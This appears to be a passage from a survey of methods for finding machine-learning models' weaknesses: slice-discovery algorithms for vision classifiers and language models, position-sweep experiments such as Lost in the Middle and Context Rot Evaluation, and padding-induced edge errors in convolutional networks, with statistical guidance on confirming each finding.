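The measured gap depended heavily on the comparison sample. CLIP tends to return clear, typical photographs, which are easier for the network. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli. An accuracy of 65% on the photographs for a hypothesis would therefore be 23 points below accuracy on the CLIP sample, but 7 points above accuracy on all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues used the CLIP sample so that both sides of the comparison had the same bias.

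The study's matching photographs came from the same pool that the algorithms had searched, so they could include failures from the slice itself. This would tend to make hypotheses look more accurate than they were. The samples were also small. With 15 matching photographs, 100 comparison photographs and true error rates of 30% and 10%, the uncertainty on the difference between the two rates is about 24 percentage points either way.

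### Describing inputs before looking for errors

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the order of work. A version of GPT that can process images first proposes attributes, such as an object's colour, its pose or the clutter behind it, and tags every image for each attribute. The program then searches combinations of tags shared by at least ten images and keeps those on which accuracy is more than 20 points below the overall figure. The tags describe the image rather than the outcome, so a slice contains successes as well as failures, which avoids the mistake in the zebra example.

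It does not prevent chance findings, because the program examines a huge number of slices and its selection rule includes no test of statistical significance. One classifier in the experiments sorted photographs into five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, and was 78% accurate on a separate test set. If its errors were scattered at random, a slice of ten images would still have about a 5% chance of scoring more than 20 points below that accuracy. A search through 10,000 slices of that size would find nearly 500 such slices by chance.

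HiBug2 found 1,086 weak slices for this classifier. There is indirect evidence that many were real. When Chen and colleagues added training images from the weakest slices, accuracy on separate data rose to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added the same number of random images.

The 1,086 slices are certainly not 1,086 separate faults. If every image has 20 tags, a single image belongs to 1,140 combinations of three, so a handful of similar failures can show up in hundreds of slices. Chen and colleagues tested this by repairing one slice, white teddy bears that were sitting. They trained the classifier further on 20 new images of this kind and measured its accuracy again:

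| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Other weak slices that shared a tag with them | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Weak slices that shared no tag with them | 82.9% | 79.1% |

They conclude that different slices may share the same bug. A gain of 2.2 points after one repair is only slight evidence of a shared fault, but because the slices overlap, they should not each be counted as a separate weakness. The drop on slices with no shared tag suggests that a targeted repair can make the model worse elsewhere.

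Four networks that detect cars and pedestrians shared more of their weak slices than three bear classifiers did. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by an average of 86% among the detectors and 31% among the classifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detection failures come from difficulties in the task itself, such as hidden objects, while the classification failures come more from each model's training data.

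Combinations of tags describe relations between objects poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not show that a person is in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some descriptions from general knowledge and others from captions of images in the dataset. A second model, which handles both images and text, then scores how well each object matches each description, from 0 to 1.

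If a description picks out a real weakness, errors should become more common as the match score rises. GH-ESD tests this by fitting straight lines to errors against match scores in successive windows of scores above 0.5. It accepts the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In the published examples, it accepted dumpsters that look like trucks and rejected very distant cars, because the errors did not rise consistently with the score. The test was inconclusive for cars severely hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

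Three computer vision researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure for a benchmark, and annotators marked the examples. Of the ten best-matching objects for each kind, 73% were correct for GH-ESD and 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, and a language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known failure. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which the model judged 36% relevant.

The slope test is fairly lenient because it takes the steepest of many slopes, and a window may contain as few as five objects. If five objects have match scores evenly spaced from 0.7 to 0.9 and the model fails on the top two, the slope is 6, which is 30 times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation that had to be strong and statistically significant. It did about as well against the benchmark and remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses, so it is the safer choice.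 Neither version replaces a test on new data, since GH-ESD tests some of the descriptions on the same images they came from.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) returns to clustering failures, this time in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size or the background of the photograph, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE clusters only the misclassified images, using the model's predictions for the concepts that most affect its answer. Each slice therefore comes with a list of concepts that may explain the errors.

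On four datasets with known weak groups, 78% to 100% of the ten top-ranked images in the best-matching slices belonged to the right group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. The method needs a model of this special type and good concept labels.

Its slices contain only misclassified images, so they can't be used to measure how often the model fails. One slice contained land birds in front of water that the model had classified as water birds. The model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size" for these images, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, which is a useful clue to why it misclassified them. But the model correctly classified about 80% of all land birds in front of water, so anyone who took the slice as typical of the group would have greatly overestimated the weakness.

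### Weak skills in language models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A language model first writes a short description of the skill that each test question requires. A program then clusters the descriptions into groups and keeps splitting each group until only single questions remain, which produces a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow ones further down. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

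To find weaknesses, EvalTree works down the tree and tests whether accuracy on each group is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups also fail this test. This prevents it from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

A model falls significantly below a 60% threshold, at the usual 5% level, if it gets 13 or fewer questions right in a group of 30. If the model's true accuracy were 60% on each of 200 such groups, about ten would still score that low by chance. Zeng and colleagues note that they do not correct for these chance results and leave the user to allow for them when choosing the threshold.

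They do, however, check the results on separate questions. They built each tree from one part of a benchmark, then placed questions from another part in it using only descriptions of the skills required. The models' accuracy on the new questions in weak groups was generally below the threshold, as expected if the weaknesses were real. On MATH and on a set of real user requests, EvalTree also found lower-performing groups than two earlier methods did.

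The weaknesses were also useful for training. Zeng and colleagues generated extra mathematics problems aimed at the weak skills of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training on them raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems.

One apparent weakness was a fault in the scoring. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of questions about sensitive communication. Many of these were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A confirmation set judged by the same voters would have reproduced the low ranking, so a tester should read some of the answers before concluding that the model is weak.

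### A protocol for confirming a slice

A tester who has a suspected slice from any of these methods can confirm or reject it in four steps:

1. Write the description as a rule that two people could apply to a new input and get the same answer. "At least one zebra and at least one living person are visible" is usable, while "cluttered zebra photos" is not.
2. Collect new inputs that match the rule, and comparison inputs that do not, from the same source and by the same search method. Whoever sorts and labels them should not see the model's answers.
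3. Before running the model, decide how large a gap in error rates would count as a weakness and how many inputs to test.
4. Run the model and compare the observed gap, with its margin of uncertainty, to the gap chosen in advance.

If new inputs are hard to obtain, the tester can set aside half of the original data before the search begins. This leaves fewer examples in which to discover a weakness, but the tester can then check it on data the search didn't use.

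The required number of inputs follows from the gap. Suppose the tester decides that only a gap of more than 10 points would matter, and will confirm the slice if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies above 10. With $n$ inputs on each side and error rates $e_S$ and $e_{\bar S}$ inside and outside the slice, the interval is approximately

$$(e_S - e_{\bar S}) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{e_S(1-e_S) + e_{\bar S}(1-e_{\bar S})}{n}} .$$

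If the true error rates are 30% and 10%, the tester needs about 235 inputs on each side for an 80% chance of confirming the slice.

Suppose the classifier then misclassifies 71 of the 235 photographs of zebras with people and 24 of the 235 without people. The gap is 20 points, with an interval from 13 to 27, which confirms the weakness. If it misclassifies 24 in each group, the interval runs from about −5.5 to 5.5 points, which rules out a gap of 10. An interval that includes 10 is inconclusive, and the tester needs a larger sample.

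After a failed test, a tester who uses the new errors to narrow the description, perhaps to zebras with *several* people, needs new photographs to confirm it. The narrower description may well be a better hypothesis, but the photographs it was based on are now part of the discovery set.

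## Errors that depend on position

Slice-discovery algorithms are poor at finding weaknesses that depend on where content appears in the input. A tester can look for these weaknesses directly with a position sweep, which moves the same content through a series of positions while keeping the input length and surrounding material the same.

### How a sweep works

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested language models on 800 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. They wrote ten prompts per question that differed only in the position of the answer document, and gave all ten to each model.

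Using the same questions at every position makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that $b$ of $n$ questions go from right to wrong when the document moves, and $c$ go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy, with its 95% interval, is approximately

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

If a model gets 60% of the same 800 questions right at each of two positions, and only 80 answers switch between right and wrong, the uncertainty in the accuracy difference is 2.2 points either way. With a separate sample of 800 questions at each position, it would be 4.8 points.

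A flat result means little unless the model had room to do better or worse. Behera and colleagues therefore measured each model's accuracy with no answer document, and again with the answer document alone. Their main Transformer scored 9% without the document and 64% with it alone, so position could have made a large difference. One very small model's flat curve is uninformative about position because the model got only 0.9% right even with the answer document alone. The same is true of two other models' flat results on a simple retrieval task, because they scored 100% at every position.

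The experiment itself was also checked on 200 questions. With a sham answer document, the difference between the beginning and the middle was only 0.5 points. Reordering the nine other documents changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points, a useful yardstick for judging small position effects.

The wording and layout of the prompt had a larger effect. With one template, the Transformer was 7 points more accurate when the answer was at the beginning than in the middle. With another, the difference was half a point. A position curve therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so testers should try more than one prompt before attributing the curve to the model.

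In some tasks, moving the content also changes the right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct option of every multiple-choice question at A, then at B, C and D. With five worked examples in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct option was at B than when it was at A. A tendency to answer A when unsure could cause this drop, even if the model reads option B perfectly well. A tester can check for this tendency by counting how often the model picks each letter when it is wrong. The second-largest task needs the same check, because moving the second-largest number changes the position the network should output.

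### Why natural documents are not enough

Writers do not place information at random, so a model's accuracy can vary with position even if the model itself favours no position. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, tested models that match images to captions. They kept one segment of each caption, masked the rest and measured how often the model still found the right image. Accuracy was highest with the first segment and fell steadily with later ones. This could mean that the model favours the beginning, or that people mention the most important things first.

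Moving the segments showed that both were true. Every segment worked best at the beginning, wherever it had originally been. The original first segment's accuracy fell from 58% at the beginning to 28% at the end. But when Wu and Albreiki compared different segments at the same position, the original first segment was still the most useful.

The centre of a photograph usually carried the most information, but most pieces of an image worked best when placed at the beginning or end of the order in which the model processes them. Breaking down results on natural images by position would have mixed the effects of content and position, and could have hidden both.

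Many tests of language models do not control where the relevant information appears in the input. Zhang and colleagues audited 11 benchmarks for long inputs in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, and found that six left this information wherever it occurred in the source documents.

A tester can still use natural text if every piece of it takes every position. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare with others. For each document, they measured the similarity $\sigma$ between the list for the whole document and the list for each article alone, then fitted

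$$\sigma = \beta_0 + \sum_{p=2}^{n} \beta_p\,[\text{article is at position } p] + \text{error}.$$

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_p$ is the average difference between position $p$ and the first position. Most of these differences were clearly negative. The whole-document lists reflected the first article best, whichever article that was.

Different orders of the same articles are not independent evidence. Five articles have 120 possible orders, so the 1,080 five-article documents came from only nine sets of articles. Schuhmacher and colleagues allowed for this by treating each set as a group when they calculated the uncertainty, but such calculations tend to understate it with only nine groups. The results for three articles are more reliable because they come from 167 sets.

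*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* balances individual words across positions by sliding a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so each word passes through all ten positions. The resulting profiles measure how much each position influences the next-word prediction. They were almost the same for eight natural texts and a scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. However, a position can have little influence without causing errors.

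### "Lost in the Middle" and later sweeps

In *Lost in the Middle*, the best-known sweep over positions, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 10, 20 or 30 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. In the worst case, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, to below the 56.1% it scored with no documents.

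That U-shaped curve is not universal. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with material near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better with information in the middle than at the start. Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document design with newer models and found much smaller differences between positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

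Even these small gaps may overstate the effect, because the best and worst of five measurements differ by chance. Li and colleagues used 500 questions per language. If one question in ten were a coin toss at every position and the answers to the rest never changed, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points. The results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are therefore compatible with a very small effect or none.

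Tests also have to separate the effect of position from that of length, because adding documents can move the answer away from the start or end of the input. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) first moved the answer among 20 documents, then kept the answer first and varied the number of documents. Position mattered more than the number of documents in the one model tested, though the paper leaves open whether this holds for longer inputs.

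### Context Rot Evaluation

In a factorial experiment called Context Rot Evaluation, Zhang and colleagues placed the mathematics problem itself in the middle or at the end of the text, rather than moving a document that helps to answer it. The texts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each combination had 50 test problems.

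Zhang and colleagues first tested five models and later added four newer ones from the same companies. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the longest texts. They report no results with unrelated prose for the four newer models.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
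| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | – |

With worked solutions as filler, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the same in the middle as at the end at all three lengths, and Kimi k2.5's scores at the two positions differed by at most 6 points. A test with only that filler would have missed the weakness in both models, which did clearly worse in the middle when the surrounding problems had no solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2's drop of 22 points is uncertain, because its accuracy in the middle was 76% with one random seed and 90% with another.

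The newer models did better with worked solutions. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points where MiMo-v2-Flash had lost 88, and the other three newer models stayed within 4 points. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the newer models differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training, and a "Pro" model may not be a direct successor to a "Flash" one. With unanswered problems, all four newer models still lost between 16 and 56 points at every length.

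Length did not act in a consistent way either. The full results for MiMo-v2-Flash show accuracy at the end, followed by accuracy in the middle:

| Filler | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 96% → 84% | 98% → 74% | 96% → 8% |
| Unanswered problems | 98% → 22% | 96% → 76% | 98% → 4% |
| Unrelated prose | 96% → 96% | 96% → 96% | 98% → 100% |

With worked solutions, the loss grew as the texts got longer. With unanswered problems, it was severe in the shortest and longest texts and moderate in those of middle length. For Kimi k2.5, the loss with unanswered problems shrank from 54 to 42 to 36 points as the texts got longer.

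Large losses generally occurred only when the problem was in the middle of the text and the filler contained competing problems. Prose filler did no harm in the middle, with the main exception of Qwen 2.5-7B, which lost about 30 points in the two longer texts. Mathematical filler did little harm when the problem came at the end. In the shortest texts, it lowered the first five models' accuracy there by at most 6 points compared with no filler. Averages hide these differences. MiMo-v2-Flash lost an average of 35 points in the middle across the nine comparisons in the table, but every one of the nine losses was more than 10 points away from that average.

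Fifty problems per combination are enough to establish the largest effects but not the small ones. After correction for 27 comparisons, only six of the drops with worked solutions as filler were statistically significant. In the shortest texts with this filler, MiMo-v2-Flash went from 48 correct answers to 42. If the two groups of 50 were unrelated samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. If they were the same 50 problems and the only change was six answers going from right to wrong, the probability would be 3%. Zhang and colleagues used a test for unrelated samples, so a paired analysis might have confirmed more of the moderate drops.

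Testing more conditions leaves fewer examples for each. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a test with four lengths, ten positions, four kinds of distracting text and four kinds of reasoning, which makes 640 combinations with five examples each. Five examples are too few to show that one combination is weak, but the 320 examples at each position are enough to estimate that position's average effect. The results for MiMo-v2-Flash show that this average can be a poor guide to any particular combination.

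### A second copy of the problem

A model might fail on a problem in the middle of a long text because the text leaves it unable to solve the problem at all. To test this, Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. For comparison, they tried two copies in the middle. The table gives results for five of the nine models on the shortest texts. The filler was worked solutions for Qwen 2.5-7B and unanswered problems for the others.

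| Model | End only | Middle only | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

With a copy of the problem added at the end of the text, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. In the longest texts, two of the four models tested also did. The other two fell short by 10 and 12 points, or five and six problems out of 50, which could be chance.

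These results show that the models could still solve the problem and that a copy in the middle did not stop them from doing so. They do not show why the middle copy alone was not enough, because adding a copy at the end puts the problem close to the answer, repeats it and makes it stand out from the filler at the same time. Zhang and colleagues accept this and treat the probe only as a consistency check.

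Placing two copies of the problem in the middle partly separates the effects of repetition and position, because it adds repetition without moving the problem to the end. This raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92%, so position alone can hardly explain its errors. Repetition may have helped by making it easier to identify which problem mattered. It did not improve Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy and improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only slightly.

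A more precise test would leave the full problem in the middle and end the text with a short pointer that identifies the problem without repeating its numbers, such as "Answer the problem about the bakery". If accuracy recovered, that would mean the model could use the information in the middle but had not known which problem to answer. If accuracy stayed low, that would mean the model had trouble using information from that position.

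### Answers to the wrong problem

The wrong answers provide a clue. As mentioned earlier, 76% of the first five models' errors in the middle matched a filler answer, compared with 22% at the end. Most answers are small whole numbers, so some matches are coincidences. If 22% is the rate of coincidence, and a share $a$ of the middle errors really are answers to a filler problem, then

$$a + 0.22\,(1-a) = 0.76,$$

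which gives $a \approx 0.69$. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the errors in the middle came from answering the wrong problem.

The estimate is rough because a longer text contains more filler problems, so a wrong answer is more likely to match one of their answers by accident. With worked solutions, Qwen 2.5-7B's match rate at the end rose from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 36% at 32,000. The 76% is also an average over errors, so it mostly reflects the models that made the most errors. At 8,000 tokens, filler answers accounted for 77% to 82% of MiMo-v2-Flash's errors in the middle, but only 14% to 18% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

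The type of filler affected which wrong answer a model gave. When the filler problems in the shortest texts came with worked solutions, every wrong answer Qwen 2.5-7B gave to a problem in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem. When the filler problems had no solutions, 57% of its wrong answers matched the answer to some filler problem, but only 5% matched the last. The model may have been copying the nearest solution when there was one to copy, and it seems to have solved other problems from elsewhere in the text when there wasn't.

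These patterns make it plausible that distraction explains much of the effect. Zhang and colleagues allow for this explanation when the filler consists of unanswered questions. A problem at the end of a text is obviously the one to answer, but a problem surrounded by similar ones has to be marked as the target. The paper does not print the instruction that identified the target problem, so it is hard to judge how clear that instruction was.

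A second task supports the alternative reading. Zhang and colleagues put multiple-choice science questions at the end of texts filled with unanswered questions. The end was the most favourable position, but the three models tested this way still scored 28 to 46 points lower than with no filler. Competing questions can therefore cause large losses by themselves. When the filler was worked solutions, moving the science questions to the middle lowered the accuracy of all nine models by 6 to 40 points, but only the drop for Qwen 2.5-7B was clearly larger than chance would explain.

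### Why the studies disagree

Losses of up to 94 points are hard to reconcile with the gaps of 2 to 7 points that Li and colleagues found. Differences between the models tested do not fully explain the discrepancy, because results also differ for the same model. Li and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.2 as almost immune to position when it reasons at length before answering, but when Zhang and colleagues tested it in its reasoning mode with unanswered problems as filler, it lost 14 to 22 points.

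The most important difference is probably which part of the prompt moves. Li and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues before them, kept the question at the end and moved only the document with the answer, so the model didn't have to search for the question. Context Rot Evaluation moves the question itself, so the model has to find both the question and the information needed to answer it. A result from one design is therefore weak evidence about the other. The studies that move documents are more relevant to a search tool, where the user's question comes last, while Context Rot Evaluation is more relevant to an assistant that must act on a request buried in a long email thread.

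In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied systems that search a collection and put the passages they find into a prompt. In a controlled test, they varied the position of one relevant passage among four that were easy to ignore. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% when the relevant passage was second to 82.7% when it was fifth, next to the question. Across models, position changed accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

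They then replaced one of the easy passages with a hard distractor, a passage that lacks the answer but usually leads the model to give one anyway. The distractor reduced accuracy most in the positions where a relevant passage was most helpful. Accuracy was 76.7% with the relevant passage fifth and the distractor third, and 71.6% with the two swapped.

Real search results tend to contain both relevant passages and distractors near the top of the ranking. When Cuconasu and colleagues put the highest-ranked of five real results in the favoured positions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a random order. None of their arrangements differed significantly from random order. They conclude that position matters only marginally in practice because the favoured positions help distractors as much as relevant passages.

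Their controlled test also suggests a simpler reason. Accuracy averaged 80.3% over the five places, so always putting the relevant passage in the best place could have improved on random order by only 2.4 points. With such short prompts, there was little to gain even without hard distractors. The finding is therefore good evidence that reordering a handful of search results is not worth much effort, but it does not contradict large effects in texts of 64,000 tokens.

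In *Beyond the Haystack*, Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues (2025) report no correlation between position and accuracy. They asked five models about details in American court opinions, such as whether the text cited a particular case. The opinions were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not answer from memory. The main finding was that models scored 9 to 15 points higher when the whole text was shuffled. The researchers tested position to check that it did not explain this gap.

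The result is weak evidence about position. The tasks had only 62 to 100 cases each. If 62 cases were spread over five positions, about 12 would fall at each, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 12 cases is uncertain by about 25 points either way. Most questions also had two possible answers, so a model that misses the relevant phrase but guesses evenly is still right half the time. A 20-point drop in how often it finds the phrase would then lower its accuracy by only 10 points. Finally, Srikumar and colleagues shuffled nearby text when comparing positions, so the surroundings changed too.

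A correlation can also miss the pattern that Liu and colleagues described. If accuracy were 90% at both ends of a document and 60% in the middle, a straight line fitted to the results would be flat, so the correlation would be zero. Comparing the middle with the ends avoids this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%, a tester would need about 290 opinions in each of two separate groups. If each opinion were tested in both positions, and a fifth of the answers changed between them, about 150 opinions would be enough.

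## Errors near the edges of an input

Some position effects happen because an item near the edge of an input has less around it than an item in the middle. Many image models use convolution, in which a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and combines each pixel with its neighbours. A filter five pixels wide needs two neighbours on each side, but the last pixel in a row has none on its right. As *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) describes, the filter can shift inwards and take four neighbours from the left, or the designer can add padding, artificial data around the border. Designers usually use zeros, which is called zero padding.

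Edges also cut things off. A photograph may show only the front half of a bus, and a text may stop in the middle of a sentence at a length limit. Models also tend to get less training near such a limit, because only the longest texts reach it. If one training text in fifty reaches the last tenth of the maximum length, the model gets at most a fiftieth as much training at each position there as at the first word, which every text has.

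### Structural edges and decision boundaries

Structural edges, where the input stops or the model's capacity ends, are different from decision boundaries, which separate inputs with different right answers. In the task of finding the second-largest number, the tenth position is a structural edge, while two nearly equal numbers put the input close to a decision boundary wherever they appear. Sums near a multiple of 1,000 are also close to a decision boundary, which is unrelated to the ends of the input.

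A structural edge can move an input closer to a decision boundary by cutting part of it off. For example, when the frame hides the back of a bus, the rest may look like a lorry. If a detector misses cut-off objects more often than whole ones, it will miss objects more often near the border, where more of them are cut off, even if position makes no other difference. As with matching on difficulty, this gap disappears when the tester compares whole objects near the border with whole objects elsewhere. Better padding would not help this detector, because it cannot restore the parts of objects that lie outside the image.

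### Distance from the start, distance from the end and relative depth

Suppose a model gets 40% of items wrong in the last fifteen places of a 100-place sequence and 5% wrong elsewhere. An item at place 90 is 90 places from the start, 10 from the end and nine-tenths of the way through. To find out which of these affects the error rate, the tester has to vary the sequence length, as described earlier. The table gives the error rate that each explanation predicts when the length doubles.

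| Item | Places to the end | Relative depth | Distance from start matters | Distance from end matters | Relative depth matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 90 in 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Place 90 in 200 | 110 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Place 190 in 200 | 10 | 0.95 | no prediction | 40% | 40% |
| Place 180 in 200 | 20 | 0.90 | no prediction | 5% | 40% |

If the error rate stays at 40% at place 90 in 200, distance from the start is the best explanation. If it falls to 5% there and errors return at place 190, distance from the start is ruled out, but relative depth and distance from the end both remain possible. Place 190 in 200 has the same relative depth as place 95 in 100, where the model also failed. Testing place 180 can separate the two explanations. An error rate near 40% would point to relative depth, because place 180 is at the same relative depth as place 90 in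 100, where the rate was 40%. A rate near 5% would point to distance from the end, because place 180 is as far from the end as place 80 in 100, where the rate was 5%.

High error rates at both place 90 and place 190 could mean that longer sequences are harder everywhere. A test at place 140, far from both, would check this. To move the item from place 90 to place 190 without changing the material near it, the tester should add 100 places of filler well before the item and keep the ten places after it unchanged.

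Steady trends are harder to assign than sudden changes. An item at place $k$ in a sequence of length $L$ is $L-k$ places from the end, and the two distances always add up to the length. If the error rate rises by $a$ for each place from the start, $b$ for each place from the end and $c$ for each place of total length, then

$$a\,k + b\,(L-k) + c\,L = (a+c)\,k + (b+c)\,(L-k).$$

Only $a+c$ and $b+c$ affect the result, so testing more lengths cannot separate the three rates. A tester can separate them only with a further assumption, such as that length has no effect of its own. A jump in errors at a fixed distance from the end does not have this problem.

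### Approaching the context limit

Veseli and colleagues tested six open language models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They varied both the position of a relevant passage, which they put at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and the length of the whole input, from 6% to 100% of the window. A typical passage stated that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The models answered one yes-or-no question about a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?) and another that required reasoning (is Samantha younger than Julian?).

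Once inputs filled more than half of the context window, accuracy for passages at the start fell to or below accuracy for passages in the middle, while accuracy for passages at the end held up. On questions about stated facts, accuracy was already lower at the start than in the middle when inputs filled half of the window. The dip in the middle was deepest when the input filled about a quarter of the window for reasoning questions, and about 38% for stated facts. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage was at the end and worst when it was at the start.

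A passage at the very start of an input has the same distance from the start and the same relative depth at every input length, so neither can explain why accuracy there fell as inputs got longer. Its distance from the end grew along with the total length. Veseli and colleagues conclude that in long inputs, accuracy depends on how close the passage is to the end.

Distance from the end cannot be the whole explanation. In short inputs, accuracy was higher with the passage at the start than in the middle, even though the start is farther from the end. In some models, reasoning accuracy with the passage in the middle was also higher when the window was full than when it was somewhat more than half full, even though the passage was farther from the end in the full window. A direct check would compare the middle of a full window with the start of a half-full one. Both are half a window from the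 end, so accuracy should be equal if only that distance matters.

The share of the context window filled appears to matter more than the number of tokens. An input of 8,000 tokens fills Llama-3-70B's window but only about 6% of Llama-3.1-70B's, yet the two models showed similar trends when Veseli and colleagues measured length as a share of the window. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in training. Veseli and colleagues suggest that heavier training on short texts may explain the dip in short inputs, but they did not test this. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the halfway mark may not apply to newer ones.

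Position affected reasoning mostly because models failed to find the passage. When a model answered the stated-fact question correctly, its reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of reasoning questions correctly when it got the stated-fact question right and 38% when it got it wrong. This split is imperfect because models guess some yes-or-no answers correctly.

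### How padding causes errors

Padding can cause errors well inside an image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a small, visible light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after a slight shift. They gave the network an image of all zeros, so any pattern in its internal activity had to come from the network itself. A one-pixel line appeared around the border after the second layer. It thickened and spread inwards in later layers, producing a band near the top of the image where the detector was biased towards predicting "background".

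The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light in this band a score of only 7%, but found it when the researchers shifted the scene up or down. Mirror padding, which fills the frame with reflected border pixels, made lights in the band detectable. This boundary effect extended inwards from the edge, so a tester who compared only the outermost pixels with the rest could have missed it.

Padding also affects how much each pixel contributes to the result. With a 3 × 3 filter, an interior pixel is used in nine calculations, while a corner pixel is used in only one without padding, or four with a one-pixel frame of zeros. These differences grow with each layer.

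Image size can also affect how a classifier treats the edges. Many classifiers shrink an image five times using a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. If the image is 224 pixels wide with a zero added at each end, the filter uses the zero on the left but stops at the image's last pixel on the right. This happens at every shrinking step. At a width of 225, the filter uses both zeros each time. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers at 225 × 225, which added no image information, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points in all five. If the change made no difference, all five would improve about 3% of the time.

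In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed that networks can use zero padding to learn where a pixel is in an image. They trained a small module to reconstruct each pixel's horizontal position from a classifier's internal activity. On plain white images, which contain no clues to position, the correlation with the true positions was 0.99. Without the classifier, the module's correlation was zero. A network with this information can treat the same object differently in different places, even far from the border.

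In *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, Niemitalo, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sharpen satellite images. They measured how padding affected the error, both overall and in rings one input pixel wide. Padding predicted from nearby pixels reduced the error by less than 1% overall and by up to 2% in the outermost ring. Leaving that ring out of the output reduced the average error by 2.4%.

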